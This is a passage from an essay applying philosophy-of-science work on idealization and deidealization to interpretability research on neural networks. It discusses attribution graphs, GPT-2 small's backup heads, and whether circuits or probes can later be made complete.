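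Once researchers had answered every question that mattered for safety, someone who followed the completeness ideal would go on to explain the remaining interference weights, and a pragmatist would presumably stop. Many ambitious researchers might stop too, since even Gao defends full understanding largely by its practical benefits. The two sides therefore seem fairly close on the final aim, and most of their dispute appears to be about tractability and time.

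Gao and the DeepMind team differ more over how to rank the explanations they have now. Suppose a new method doubled the share of a network that people could explain but didn't help with any proxy task. Gao would probably call that progress, but the DeepMind team would have little reason to. In Weisberg's terms, they disagree about an ideal's evaluative role, and they could do so even if they shared a regulative ideal.

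We may soon be able to run this test. If maps of whole networks, like the one Cammarata proposes, become reliable and easy to produce and pragmatists still show no interest in them, it will be hard to argue that the dispute was only about the effort of making them.

### Whether simplifications can be undone

Pragmatists who want a full account can say they are only postponing it. This assumes that someone can later restore what researchers leave out now. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, think philosophers have made this restoration look too easy. Drawing on work by Marcel Boumans, they distinguish factors that a model treats as absent, as negligible and as constant.

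Attribution graphs contain all three. They leave out inactive features, prune weak edges and hold attention patterns fixed. Restoring the pruned edges is easy but makes the graph harder to read. It may still be important, since Knuuttila and Morgan point out that factors too small to matter individually can make a difference together. Letting attention vary is much harder, because the simple formula for an edge depends on attention being fixed. Knuuttila and Morgan describe the same problem in economics, where a model's mathematics may depend on an assumption, so that removing it means reformulating the model.

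They also see no reason to expect one correction to work everywhere. Economists who adapt a model to one place may have to simplify it again before adapting it to another. The error terms in an attribution graph are similarly limited, since researchers have to calculate new ones for every prompt.

Adding detail can make a model less realistic. Levins gives the example of a model in which plant growth depends on "nutrients", which is vague but true. If the modeller replaces that variable with zinc and magnesium, the model misrepresents plants by omitting nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Similarly, "several heads can take over the copying" is true of GPT-2 small, but a diagram that shows only two of the eight backup heads wrongly suggests that the other six do nothing.

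Luo and Chua are more optimistic because they think that removing some idealizations can be enough to justify a model. They agree that scientists can't remove all of them, since nobody has a full representation of the world to return to. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later included it, and his model refined Bohr's energy levels and agreed with Bohr's model at low speeds. That gave physicists some reason to trust Bohr's simplification, even though both models still treated the proton as having no internal structure.

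Neural networks are unusual because researchers have a full representation of them, at least of the arithmetic. They can run the real network beside the simplified one and measure the difference, as Wang and colleagues did with their circuit. This makes simplifications much easier to check than in most sciences. Removing a simplification is still hard, because researchers have to explain what causes the difference.

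Whether researchers can build on today's work also depends on the kind of explanation they choose. If a circuit leaves out the neurons, it is clear what is missing, and later researchers can try to add it. A probe doesn't describe a mechanism at all, and making it more accurate doesn't change that. A team that spends several years improving probes may end up with excellent alarms and a list of behaviours worth investigating, but it will still have to start the full account of the mechanism almost from the beginning.
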